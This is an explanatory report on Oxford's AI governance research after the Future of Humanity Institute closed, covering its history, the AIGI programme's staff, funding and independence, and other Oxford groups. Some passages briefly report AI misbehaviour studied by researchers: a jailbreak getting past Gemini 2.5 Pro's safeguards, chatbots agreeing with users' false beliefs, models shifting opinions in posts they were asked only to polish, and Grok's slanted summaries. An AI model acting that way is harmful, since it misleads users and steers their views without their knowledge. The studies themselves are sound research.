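# The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and AI policy research at Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute

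## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and why did Oxford close it?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford from 2005 until 16 April 2024. The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed it. Its staff studied large questions about humanity's future, and in its last decade they did much of the earliest academic research on AI governance. FHI's governance group left the University in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The largest share of Oxford's current work on governing advanced AI takes place at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), which was announced in September 2023, seven months before FHI closed.

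### AI governance, frontier AI and compute

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI, and also the study of them. GovAI sorts most of its research under four questions that give a fair idea of the field: how developers can decide responsibly what to build and release, how governments can use regulation to make developers behave well, what international coordination can do about the risks, and how decisions about access to computing power change the outcome.

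Much of the work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because dangerous new abilities are likely to appear there first. For example, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that more than one leading company had warned that its next generation of systems could plausibly help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons.

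In AI policy, "compute" means the chips, servers and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Governments care about it because it is easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy almost for free. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which very few companies make. Inspectors can find and count these chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out this argument in a 2024 paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which GovAI named as a highlight of its year. Export controls on advanced chips rest on this reasoning, as do laws that place extra duties on a developer once a training run passes a set amount of compute. Sastry and colleagues also warned that clumsy controls could invade privacy, do economic harm and concentrate power.

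### How FHI grew, and who paid

FHI began with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford in 2005. The money paid for a few researchers for three years. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, his November 2024 history. He describes an institute in an ugly office block, with temporary contracts and no teaching duties. It belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy, an arrangement that later mattered a great deal.

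The nearest thing to an official history is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked at FHI almost from the start and presents the history as his own perspective. By his figures, 60% of FHI's money between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, the interdisciplinary school that James Martin funded and that now runs AIGI. The reinsurance company Amlin gave 20% in return for research on risk in the insurance business, and private donors gave the rest. In those years the staff took on projects they thought less important because those projects brought in funding.

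Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, brought FHI more funding. The European Research Council awarded it €2 million. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, became the main funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the Faculty's history. Elon Musk was a small funder by comparison, although when FHI closed, the Oxford Times (2024) introduced it as an institute he had once funded.

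At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff. They worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), the ethics of human enhancement, biosecurity, technical AI safety and, increasingly, AI governance.

### The governance group, and its two departures

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had taught at Yale, came to FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. He and FHI thought a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since companies and governments would still have to put it into practice. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda set out a plan for the new field. That year FHI also published Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities, which corrected several common beliefs about the race between China and the United States, and a report on malicious uses of AI. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall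 clause" to spread the gains from advanced AI across humanity instead of leaving them with private owners. Sandberg records that the governance group became FHI's largest team.

GovAI says it began as a research group at Yale in 2016, became the Oxford programme in 2017, was established as GovAI within FHI in 2018, and became independent in 2021. The EA Forum wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates its independence to June 2021.

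Accounts differ on why GovAI left. According to Sandberg, it wanted to escape bureaucratic restrictions that the Faculty's administrators had imposed. GovAI's announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, points to a senior job that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe. The University told the group that he could not hold both posts, and that GovAI's standing as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. The announcement adds that the group had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly for the "much lower administrative overhead", and that most of its members worked at other institutions. The two accounts are compatible, since Dafoe's new job probably settled the timing, while the burden of University administration made leaving attractive.

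A reader of the announcement asked how an independent GovAI, co-led by a DeepMind employee, could study the regulation of AI companies impartially. GovAI answered that people would step aside from decisions in which they had a conflict of interest, and that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. Dafoe became president, an advisory role, when GovAI relaunched, and he left the board in 2024.

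GovAI stayed in the city of Oxford for some years after leaving the University. At the relaunch it worked from the same building as FHI, and Garfinkel, its acting director, still headed FHI's AI governance team. In April 2025 GovAI moved its UK office to King's Cross in central London to recruit from a larger pool and be closer to policymakers, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, as many as FHI had at its peak, and had spent $11.9 million that year.

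### From the freeze to the closure

In 2020, after relations with FHI had been poor for some time, the Faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Ough reports that the hiring freeze came late in the year, shocked the staff, and was occasionally relaxed through negotiation. Much of the £13.3 million grant went unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the freeze and the Faculty's limited capacity to handle appointments. Some projects never started. For example, Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting effort in the first wave of Covid-19, was offered philanthropic money to extend it worldwide, but the University found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

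FHI lost people and could seldom replace them. GovAI left in 2021. In August of that year Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's training programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, writing that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the University. The letter reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom told Ough that it set FHI back administratively by about a year. By June 2022 the headcount had dropped to its 2017 level.

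In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to release a racist email that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996. He published it himself with an apology. The University suspended him while it investigated, and during those months he could not contact his colleagues. They wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the University would not discuss it with them, saying that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the University told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to his duties.

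Senior staff had meanwhile considered appointing a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom led the research. They also considered moving it to one of the colleges, to the physics department, or out of the University altogether. None of these plans worked out. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a University IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

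### Competing explanations

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Bostrom told the *Guardian*, in remarks reprinted by the Oxford Times, that there was a growing pressure to conform, at a time when most of the research team were no longer philosophers, and then "a death by bureaucracy". Sandberg gives the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account after both the funder and the University had approved it. The staff began calling that amount of work "one Oxford".

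Sandberg also lists FHI's mistakes, and his list deserves some trust because he was loyal to the institute. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", misjudged several times how other parts of the University would take a message, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who later helped to found a sister centre at Cambridge, went further and wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences that Ough collected are small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. Somebody bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges.

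The Faculty and FHI wanted different things from researchers, which seems to have been a more serious problem than the SIM card. The Faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals and made appointments that might last for decades. FHI hired people from many disciplines on contracts of two or three years, renewed perhaps 30% of them, and cared mainly whether an idea might improve the world. It had also grown larger than the Faculty that housed it. But the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute in the same Faculty that worked on big questions, was still open when Ough wrote. He calls it less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". That comparison counts against the view that the Faculty's rules alone made FHI impossible, and it lends support to Sandberg's self-criticism.

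*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, covered the closure alongside the 1996 email and the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had backed effective altruism, the philanthropic movement close to FHI. Neither affair can explain the freeze, which began about two years before either became public, but they may have made FHI harder to save. Bostrom says the University told him, when he asked, that the email had not influenced the decision.

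The University has said very little publicly. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson credited FHI with an "important contribution to this emerging field" and said researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. Bostrom says officials told him privately that the University lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted his account.

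The University has not said publicly why the Faculty imposed the freeze, who made the final decision, or on what evidence. Some former staff suspect that the Faculty sabotaged the move to physics, but have produced no proof. When Ough sent detailed questions, the University repeated the statement it had already issued, and Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined an interview. The detailed record therefore comes almost entirely from FHI's side.

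### Where the governance researchers went

By the time FHI closed, many of its governance researchers had already left. Some are still connected through GovAI, where Dafoe and Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote on AI strategy at FHI, are affiliates. Drexler's entry on an older GovAI staff list also includes a post at the Oxford Martin School. Robert Trager, who joined GovAI after it had left the University, now holds a post at Oxford and co-directs AIGI, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The table gives the most recent recorded posts of people who worked on governance at FHI.

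| Person | Part in FHI's work | Later post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founded and led the governance programme | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, Google DeepMind | GovAI staff list |
| Ben Garfinkel | Governance researcher, then head of the AI governance team | Executive Director, GovAI | GovAI report for 2025 |
| Jade Leung | Member of the early governance team | Prime Minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute | GovAI report for 2025 |
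| Toby Ord | Senior researcher; wrote on lessons from the atomic bomb for AI governance | Senior Researcher, AIGI; board member, GovAI | GovAI report for 2024 |
| Eric Drexler | Senior Research Fellow | Senior Research Fellow, RAND Europe | GovAI staff list |
| Jeffrey Ding | Wrote the 2018 report on China's AI | Associate Professor, George Washington University; board member, GovAI | GovAI report for 2024 |

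## What is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who works there and who pays for it?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is a research programme of the Oxford Martin School. Its researchers write about how governments, companies and international bodies could manage advanced AI. They also hold workshops for officials and company staff, and train doctoral students. The School launched AIGI on 4 September 2023. Charles Godfray, the School's director, said in its *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023) that recent advances in AI were "challenging our existing governance mechanisms".

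The School did not set up AIGI to replace FHI, which closed seven months later. When AIGI began, the Faculty of Philosophy had not yet decided to let FHI's last contracts lapse. But FHI had been under a hiring freeze for nearly three years, so anybody who wanted to build up governance research at Oxford had good reason to do it outside that Faculty. The School did not give this as a reason in its announcement.

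### How an Oxford Martin programme works

The Oxford Martin School pays for research programmes for a few years at a time, choosing a handful from proposals by academics across the University. Its *Funding applications open for innovations to overcome major contemporary challenges* (2022) offered £100,000 to £1 million per project over one to five years, with a first deadline of 30 January 2023. AIGI may have been funded in this round, since it launched seven months after that deadline, but the School's launch announcement does not give the round or the sum.

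Under *Research funding* (2023), the Oxford Martin School's call for the following round, applicants first send a description of at most two pages. The School's Management Committee then asks a shortlist of them for full proposals, and expects to decide about four months after the first deadline. It looks for a problem of worldwide importance, research of the highest standard, and a way for the results to reach policymakers or practitioners. It also asks why the School should pay rather than a conventional funder, because the School prefers risky ideas that research councils would turn down. Directors must have a permanent post, or a senior fellowship that will outlast the project, and they usually come from more than one department. The School likes to pay for about a fifth of the lead director's time.

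In a later round, the Oxford Martin School chose four programmes from more than 60 ideas. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Martin School* gives slightly different terms for the round now open: two to five years and £250,000 to £1 million.

Applicants must also explain how the work will continue once the School's money ends, so a programme intended to last has to start looking for outside funders early. The School began recruiting AIGI's first programme manager in autumn 2023. The University of Oxford's description of the post included helping to raise research funding as well as monitoring the budget.

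### The co-directors

Robert Trager is a political scientist who works on diplomacy, the design of international institutions and the regulation of new technology. Before moving to Oxford he was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and he has also held posts at Yale and Harvard. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) page *Robert Trager*, he is also a senior research fellow at the Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford's school of public policy, and International Governance Lead at GovAI. His title in AIGI's 2024 and 2025 newsletters is simply director, and he is its main public representative. He gave nearly 100 talks in 2024, according to AIGI's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024).

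Maike Osborne is Professor of Machine Learning. Her specialities include Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good settings for a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money. Exeter College, Oxford, where she is a fellow, lists battery monitoring, self-driving cars and the study of how pigeons navigate among the uses of her algorithms. She is better known for a 2013 paper with the economist Carl Frey, in which they estimated that 47% of jobs in the United States were at risk of automation. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Maike Osborne*, she joined the School in January 2015 as lead researcher of its programme on technology and employment, so she had experience of its programmes long before AIGI began.

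### Ten staff and 51 others

In April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed 61 people on its website. Ten had staff titles. The other 51 were affiliates, fellows and advisers, most of whom work or study elsewhere.

| Role | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, including the co-directors | 10 | Nikki Sun, research and programme manager; Nicholas Caputo, legal researcher |
| Research affiliates | 25 | Patricia Paskov, of the research organisation RAND; Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI in Beijing |
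| DPhil (doctoral) affiliates | 14 | Ben Harack; Mauricio Baker |
| Visiting fellows and senior advisers | 9 | Allan Dafoe, of Google DeepMind; Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the UK Prime Minister |
| Faculty affiliates | 3 | Noa Zilberman; Tim Rudner, of the University of Toronto |

An assessment of AIGI's achievements should keep the two groups separate. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) includes affiliates' senior posts at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute in its account of AIGI's impact. But those bodies employ the affiliates, and the appointments are better evidence of AIGI's connections than of its research.

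Marta Ziosi leads work on risk management and technical standards. Fazl Barez, who joined in early 2025, leads the technical side and has research affiliations at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Two postdoctoral researchers, Rivka Mitchell and Isaac Friend, arrived in autumn 2025. Mitchell wrote her doctoral thesis on random graphs, and Friend wrote his on quantum networks (*AIGI Autumn Newsletter*, 2025). AIGI seems willing to hire strong mathematicians and let them learn the policy afterwards.

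Ten is probably too low a figure by now, because AIGI advertised at least six more research posts during 2026, all of them fixed-term. Applications for the first, in AI and risk, closed in April. Advertisements followed for a lawyer (University of Oxford, *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Law (AI Governance Initiative)*, 2026) and a specialist in geopolitics (University of Oxford, *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics (AI Governance Initiative)*, 2026). In September AIGI advertised a one-year post, with a possible second year, for a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (University of Oxford, *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety*, 2026). In November it was looking for two people to work on ways of verifying what AI data centres do.

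### Who came from FHI and GovAI

Two of AIGI's ten staff, Toby Ord and Ben Garfinkel, worked at FHI. At AIGI, Ord has been writing essays on whether AI developers can keep improving models by adding computing power. Garfinkel's title at AIGI is postdoctoral researcher, but this is presumably not his main job, since he runs GovAI. Ord is on GovAI's board and Trager leads its international work, so three of the ten staff also have roles at GovAI.

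AIGI's affiliates have further links to FHI and GovAI. Dafoe became a visiting fellow of AIGI in 2024. Miro Pluckebaum helps AIGI with strategy while working as a programme specialist at GovAI. Nineteen months after FHI closed, AIGI introduced another affiliate, Janvi Ahuja, as a doctoral candidate at FHI and Oxford's Big Data Institute. Ahuja models the spread of infectious diseases, so the link to FHI is presumably through its biosecurity work rather than its governance group.

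AIGI and GovAI share senior people and some of their best-known papers. GovAI took over FHI's governance group, but AIGI did not take over any team from FHI.

### What AIGI has published

By early December 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications* page listed 49 entries: four from 2023, ten from 2024, 23 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. The earliest, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, came out in July 2023, six weeks before the School launched AIGI. Judging by their titles, about 20 of the 49 deal with relations between states or with international bodies. Thirty also appear on Trager's own profile. The early output in particular was close to Trager's own research programme, with changing co-authors.

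After Barez arrived, AIGI started publishing machine-learning papers on how models reason and how attackers get past their safeguards. Others now lead parts of the policy work, including Ziosi on safety standards and Matthew Sharp, an affiliate, on unequal access to AI agents.

The totals are only a rough guide to productivity, for several reasons:

- AIGI shares credit for many of the entries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, is on its list and is also one of GovAI's highlights for 2024. AIGI wrote its annual governance report for 2025 with ITU. Its report on AI safety as a global public good was a joint project with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI.
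- The entries differ greatly in kind. Long technical surveys stand next to short policy briefs and write-ups of workshops, and all count as one.
- The dates are unreliable. AIGI launched the report on global public goods at the Paris summit in February 2025, but dates it 11 March. *Agentic Inequality* has a date of August 2026, although AIGI had already summarised the paper for its readers in November 2025.
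- The list is incomplete. The Oxford Martin School shows at least four other papers on its own page about AIGI, including one on taxing AI use and one on the safety of robots.

For these reasons, the fall from 23 entries to 12 is weak evidence that AIGI has slowed down.

### Where the money comes from

AIGI's largest known grant came from Open Philanthropy, once FHI's main funder. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years, or about £1.06 million a year. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the grant in *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The grant funds a programme in technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. It supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty.

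The Oxford grant is large for a university group but modest for the field. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI was three times as big, and GovAI spent nearly nine times as much in 2025 as the Oxford grant provides in a year.

If the School's published terms applied, it could give AIGI at most £1 million over the programme's whole life, slightly less than Open Philanthropy now gives AIGI every year.

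Other known grants are small. Open Philanthropy gave another $35,000 for AIGI's research through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that helps university groups with spending and administration. The South Korean government supported a report on digital rights that AIGI produced with Demos, a British think tank (*AIGI Spring Newsletter*, 2025).

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a third private source. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $311,000 from him for AIGI's general support, though some of the fund's recommendations may never become grants. The fund had already awarded at least $30,000 of this as an advance. Several panels of evaluators scored the applications. The six evaluators on the main panel recommended nothing for AIGI, while the three on a fairness panel recommended $154,000.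 Most of the rest came from averaging all the evaluators' scores. In the same round, the fund recommended $756,000 for GovAI, most of it on condition that other donors gave too.

Much about AIGI's funding is still undisclosed. Its newsletters describe trips and workshops in detail but include no budget or list of donors. The Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* lists the two verification posts of November 2026 as part of a "grant-funded research project" but does not name the funder. That grant could be substantial, since each post lasts two years and the salaries run from about £40,000 to £59,000. Judging by the sums that are public, Open Philanthropy provides most of AIGI's money.

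### The doctoral studentships

Open Philanthropy's grant mainly pays for training. AIGI launched its technical governance programme with the Department of Engineering Science in March 2025 and planned to support four to eight DPhil students a year. The first seven began that autumn: Mauricio Baker, Michael Chen, Sergey Ichtchenko, Lucas Irwin, Avi Semler, Chandler Smith and Evžen Wybitul.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's (AIGI's) *Studentship Structure* describes two routes to a studentship. Some applicants propose their own project to Engineering Science or Computer Science, and take courses only if they need them. Others apply to a doctoral centre called Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), spend a year on advanced technical courses, and are then matched with a governance project by AIGI. ELLIS Oxford's *Maike Osborne* lists Osborne, one of AIGI's directors,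 as the director of AIMS.

Every student has two supervisors, one from a technical department and one who works on governance, policy or law. This helps because a computer scientist can easily spend four years on a verification method that no government would accept, and a policy student may propose rules that no inspector could check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG?* promises full funding and a separate computing budget, and suggests subjects such as the governance of computing infrastructure, ways to audit a model without exposing private data, and technical standards.

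The AIMS CDT's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship* offered a place starting in October 2026, supervised jointly by Osborne and Trager, with fees and a living allowance covered. By June 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had closed admissions for that year but had not named the new students.

The funding looks tight. If AIGI took seven students every year and each stayed four years, it would have 28 at once. Open Philanthropy's money would then come to about £38,000 per student per year, with nothing left for the postdocs it is also meant to support. The programme probably relies on the departments to pay part of the cost. AIGI's *How to Apply?* tells candidates to apply by early December so that the departments can consider them for their own funding.

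AIGI has started to train established academics as well. Its *Call for Applications* (2026) invited political scientists and other social scientists to join a first group of 15 to 20 fellows, who would meet online and then in Oxford in October 2026.

### How independent is it?

Open Philanthropy has funded this line of work at every stage. It supported Dafoe at Yale, gave £323,646 for his research on the politics of AI while he was at FHI, and went on to fund GovAI. One of its later grants, $441,613 for research and for training newcomers, came a month before the AIGI award (Good Ventures, *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)*, 2025). AIGI and GovAI share a major funder and senior staff, so an official who hears the same advice from both should not treat it as two independent opinions.

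Open Philanthropy has influenced which questions AIGI's researchers take up, though there is no public evidence that it has influenced a finding. It made the grant from a budget for "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" and chose to pay for technical governance, which has since become the fastest-growing part of AIGI. A funder more worried about copyright or discrimination would have funded a different programme. AIGI still publishes on other subjects, including digital rights and unequal access to AI.

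Links with industry raise a more direct conflict of interest. Two Google DeepMind employees have been visiting fellows at AIGI. Dafoe was directing the company's work on frontier safety and governance when he was appointed in 2024, and Joslyn Barnhart, who followed in 2025, works there on long-term strategy. AIGI writes about the safety policies that companies like Google DeepMind adopt and the rules that governments should impose on them. The fellows' knowledge of how a laboratory works is clearly useful for that. AIGI names their employer in its newsletters, but doesn't say there whether it pays them or which projects they must stay out of. GovAI did respond publicly when it faced the same question over Dafoe in 2021.

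AIGI does not appear to protect Google in its publications. In one 2025 paper, its researchers reported an attack that got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99% of attempts, a higher rate than for the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested. Osborne and Barez have since argued publicly for better measurement as a way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it. This is reassuring about the technical work but less informative about the policy advice, where a conflict of interest would more likely lead the group to avoid making certain proposals.

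### More than one department

FHI belonged to a single faculty, which was able to stop both its hiring and its fundraising. AIGI is harder to stop in that way because its staff and students are spread across several parts of the university. The Oxford Martin School houses its office and several of its policy researchers. Barez and Trager lead the TSG Lab in Engineering Science, and AIGI pays for posts in that department. The doctoral students belong to Engineering Science or Computer Science, and Trager has a fellowship in the Blavatnik School. A hostile department could badly damage part of the work, but the rest could continue elsewhere at Oxford.

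The School also dealt with administration early. AIGI's first programme manager had to know the University's financial rules thoroughly and work with partner departments. FHI's troubles with the Faculty were largely about administrative matters like these. AIGI also works in subjects where outside grants, laboratories and large groups are normal, so it seems less odd to its hosts than FHI did to a philosophy faculty.

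In other ways AIGI's position is no safer than FHI's was. Most of the research posts it advertised in 2026 last one or two years, if anything shorter than FHI's contracts, and the School designs its programmes to be temporary. If the usual five-year limit applies, the School's own funding will stop by autumn 2028. Open Philanthropy's four years of funding, counted from the award, end in 2029, but a student who began a four-year studentship in October 2026 will not finish until 2030.

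## Which other Oxford groups study AI policy, and where do they disagree?

AIGI focuses on the most capable models and on potentially catastrophic dangers. Most other Oxford academics who work on AI policy start from how companies, courts and social media platforms use AI today, and ask what the law should do about it.

| Group | Leading people on AI policy | Main question | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
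| AIGI | Robert Trager, Maike Osborne | How can governments and companies manage severe risks from frontier AI? | Policy analysis, machine-learning experiments |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt, Vili Lehdonvirta | How does digital technology affect people, and does the law keep up? | Audits of AI systems, legal analysis, data collection |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Edward Harcourt, Caroline Green | Which values and rights should guide the use of AI? | Philosophy, law |
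| Blavatnik School of Government | Ciaran Martin, Brianna Rosen | How should governments use AI and keep it secure? | Policy research, courses for officials |
| Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice | Philippa Webb | How can AI help people to get justice? | Legal research, work on practical tools |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Kayla Blomquist | How does rivalry between the US and China affect new technology? | Policy research |

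### The Oxford Internet Institute

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) is a University department that studies how the internet and related technologies affect society. It opened in 2001 with a donation from the software entrepreneur Stephanie Shirley and some public money. It has permanent professors and its own degrees, so losing a single grant would threaten it much less than it would threaten AIGI.

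The Oxford Internet Institute's recent work covers a range of subjects and includes *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* (2026). In one study, training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Other researchers found loopholes in the EU's new rules on reporting data centres' energy and water use.

Sandra Wachter, Professor of Technology and Regulation, and Brent Mittelstadt, Professor of Data Ethics and Policy, are OII's best-known writers on AI regulation. They often look for a harm in a particular use of AI, then ask whether European law covers it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, follows this pattern. The researchers gave language models human-written social media posts on contested subjects and told the models to improve the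 writing but keep the meaning. Software scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the models edited it.

The models changed the opinions in posts as well as the prose. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable on every subject in the main test except atheism. Those subjects included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to sound positive. That cannot explain all of it, because the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) reports that models also pushed posts against the death penalty.

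Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to work out what such edits could do to a whole network. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they see in their neighbours' posts:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · f(x_j(t))

Here x_i is person i's opinion, λ_i is their stubbornness, W_ij is the influence of neighbour j, and f is the change the AI makes to a post. In the simplest version, f moves every opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards a point the AI treats as neutral. The AI then acts like an extra neighbour who is connected to everyone in the network and never changes their mind.

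Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5, gives 20% of the weight to that original opinion, and reads posts that the AI has moved a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. But people absorb the edited opinions and write new posts, which the AI edits again, until opinions settle at about 0.64, a shift nearly three times the size of the first edit.

The evidence for the edits is good, though eight of the nine models were open-weight and many were small. The evidence for a shift in public opinion is weaker. It comes from equations and from simulations on real network data, and the researchers did not measure whether any users changed their minds. LinkedIn has also withdrawn the post-improvement feature that was the leading example.

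The most useful result for a regulator may be the audit of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers recreated its "Explain this post" feature, in which the AI model Grok adds context to users' posts, and tested it on posts about abortion. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. Because X had published the feature's code, the researchers could remove its instructions to Grok one at a time, and they traced the imbalance to a line telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. They concluded that existing EU legislation may be insufficient to deal with this kind of influence. According to the University's summary, neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act directly addresses it.

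### Where the chips are

Vili Lehdonvirta, another OII professor, studies where the world's AI chips are and who controls them. This matters for any plan to govern AI through compute, since a government can most easily inspect data centres on its own territory.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins catalogued where six large American and Chinese cloud companies rent out AI chips. They sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suitable for training models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud AI chips. When the paper came out in 2024, TIME reported that the chips were in only 30 countries, with the United States and China far ahead.

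A country can host a data centre and still depend on foreign companies for everything inside it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, 2025) therefore separated the data centre's location from the nationality of its owner and of the company that supplied the chips. Their new census covered nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports 32 countries, and that US companies operated 87 of the AI hubs.

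The census leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use, so it is a better guide to what a university or start-up can rent than to where the leading laboratories train their models. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors have also worked on the subject for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the OECD has published a pilot map of cloud compute among its members.

Zoe Hawkins has since left OII and helped found the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank. She still works with Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wú in the Digital Economic Security Lab, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Zoe Jay Hawkins*.

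### The Institute for Ethics in AI

The Institute for Ethics in AI is part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which closed FHI. The institute's *Institute team* lists 16 academics and researchers, led by the philosopher Edward Harcourt, and nine administrators. The Faculty evidently doesn't object to hosting a sizeable institute on AI. This one has more conventional academic posts than FHI had, and enough administrators to handle the kind of paperwork that caused FHI so much trouble.

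Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* traces the Institute to a £150 million gift in 2019 from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment company Blackstone. The gift also paid for a new humanities building. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the Institute who writes on privacy, told the magazine that the money protected Oxford's AI research from financial ties to AI companies. That is true of direct sponsorship, but Blackstone is a major owner of data centres and has a large stake in the industry's growth.

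Philosophers at the Institute work on trust, privacy, responsibility and the nature of artificial minds. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, studies how courts could deal with AI harms that are neither physical nor financial. Some researchers there look beyond present problems. Emma Curran, for example, writes about how to weigh risks and what people owe to those who will live in the far future, questions that FHI also studied.

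The Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which Caroline Green leads, is the part of the Institute for Ethics in AI closest to policymaking. One of its first fellows was Yuval Shany, a professor of international law. In the Institute's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Shany analyses a resolution that the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote on 6 October 2026. Thirteen states sponsored the resolution, which was the Council's first detailed one solely about AI and human rights. It lists rights that AI could endanger, including privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination, and calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

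The Institute held its first summit on AI and human rights the day before the Council adopted the resolution. Shany mentions this only in passing, and the summit would have been too late to affect the text.

### The Blavatnik School and two smaller groups

The Blavatnik School of Government trains officials and does research on public policy. Its most direct work on frontier AI is a project by Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin on protecting AI systems from theft. Martin was the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it, gets the model without paying for the training and can remove its safeguards. This problem is much closer to AIGI's concerns than to OII's.

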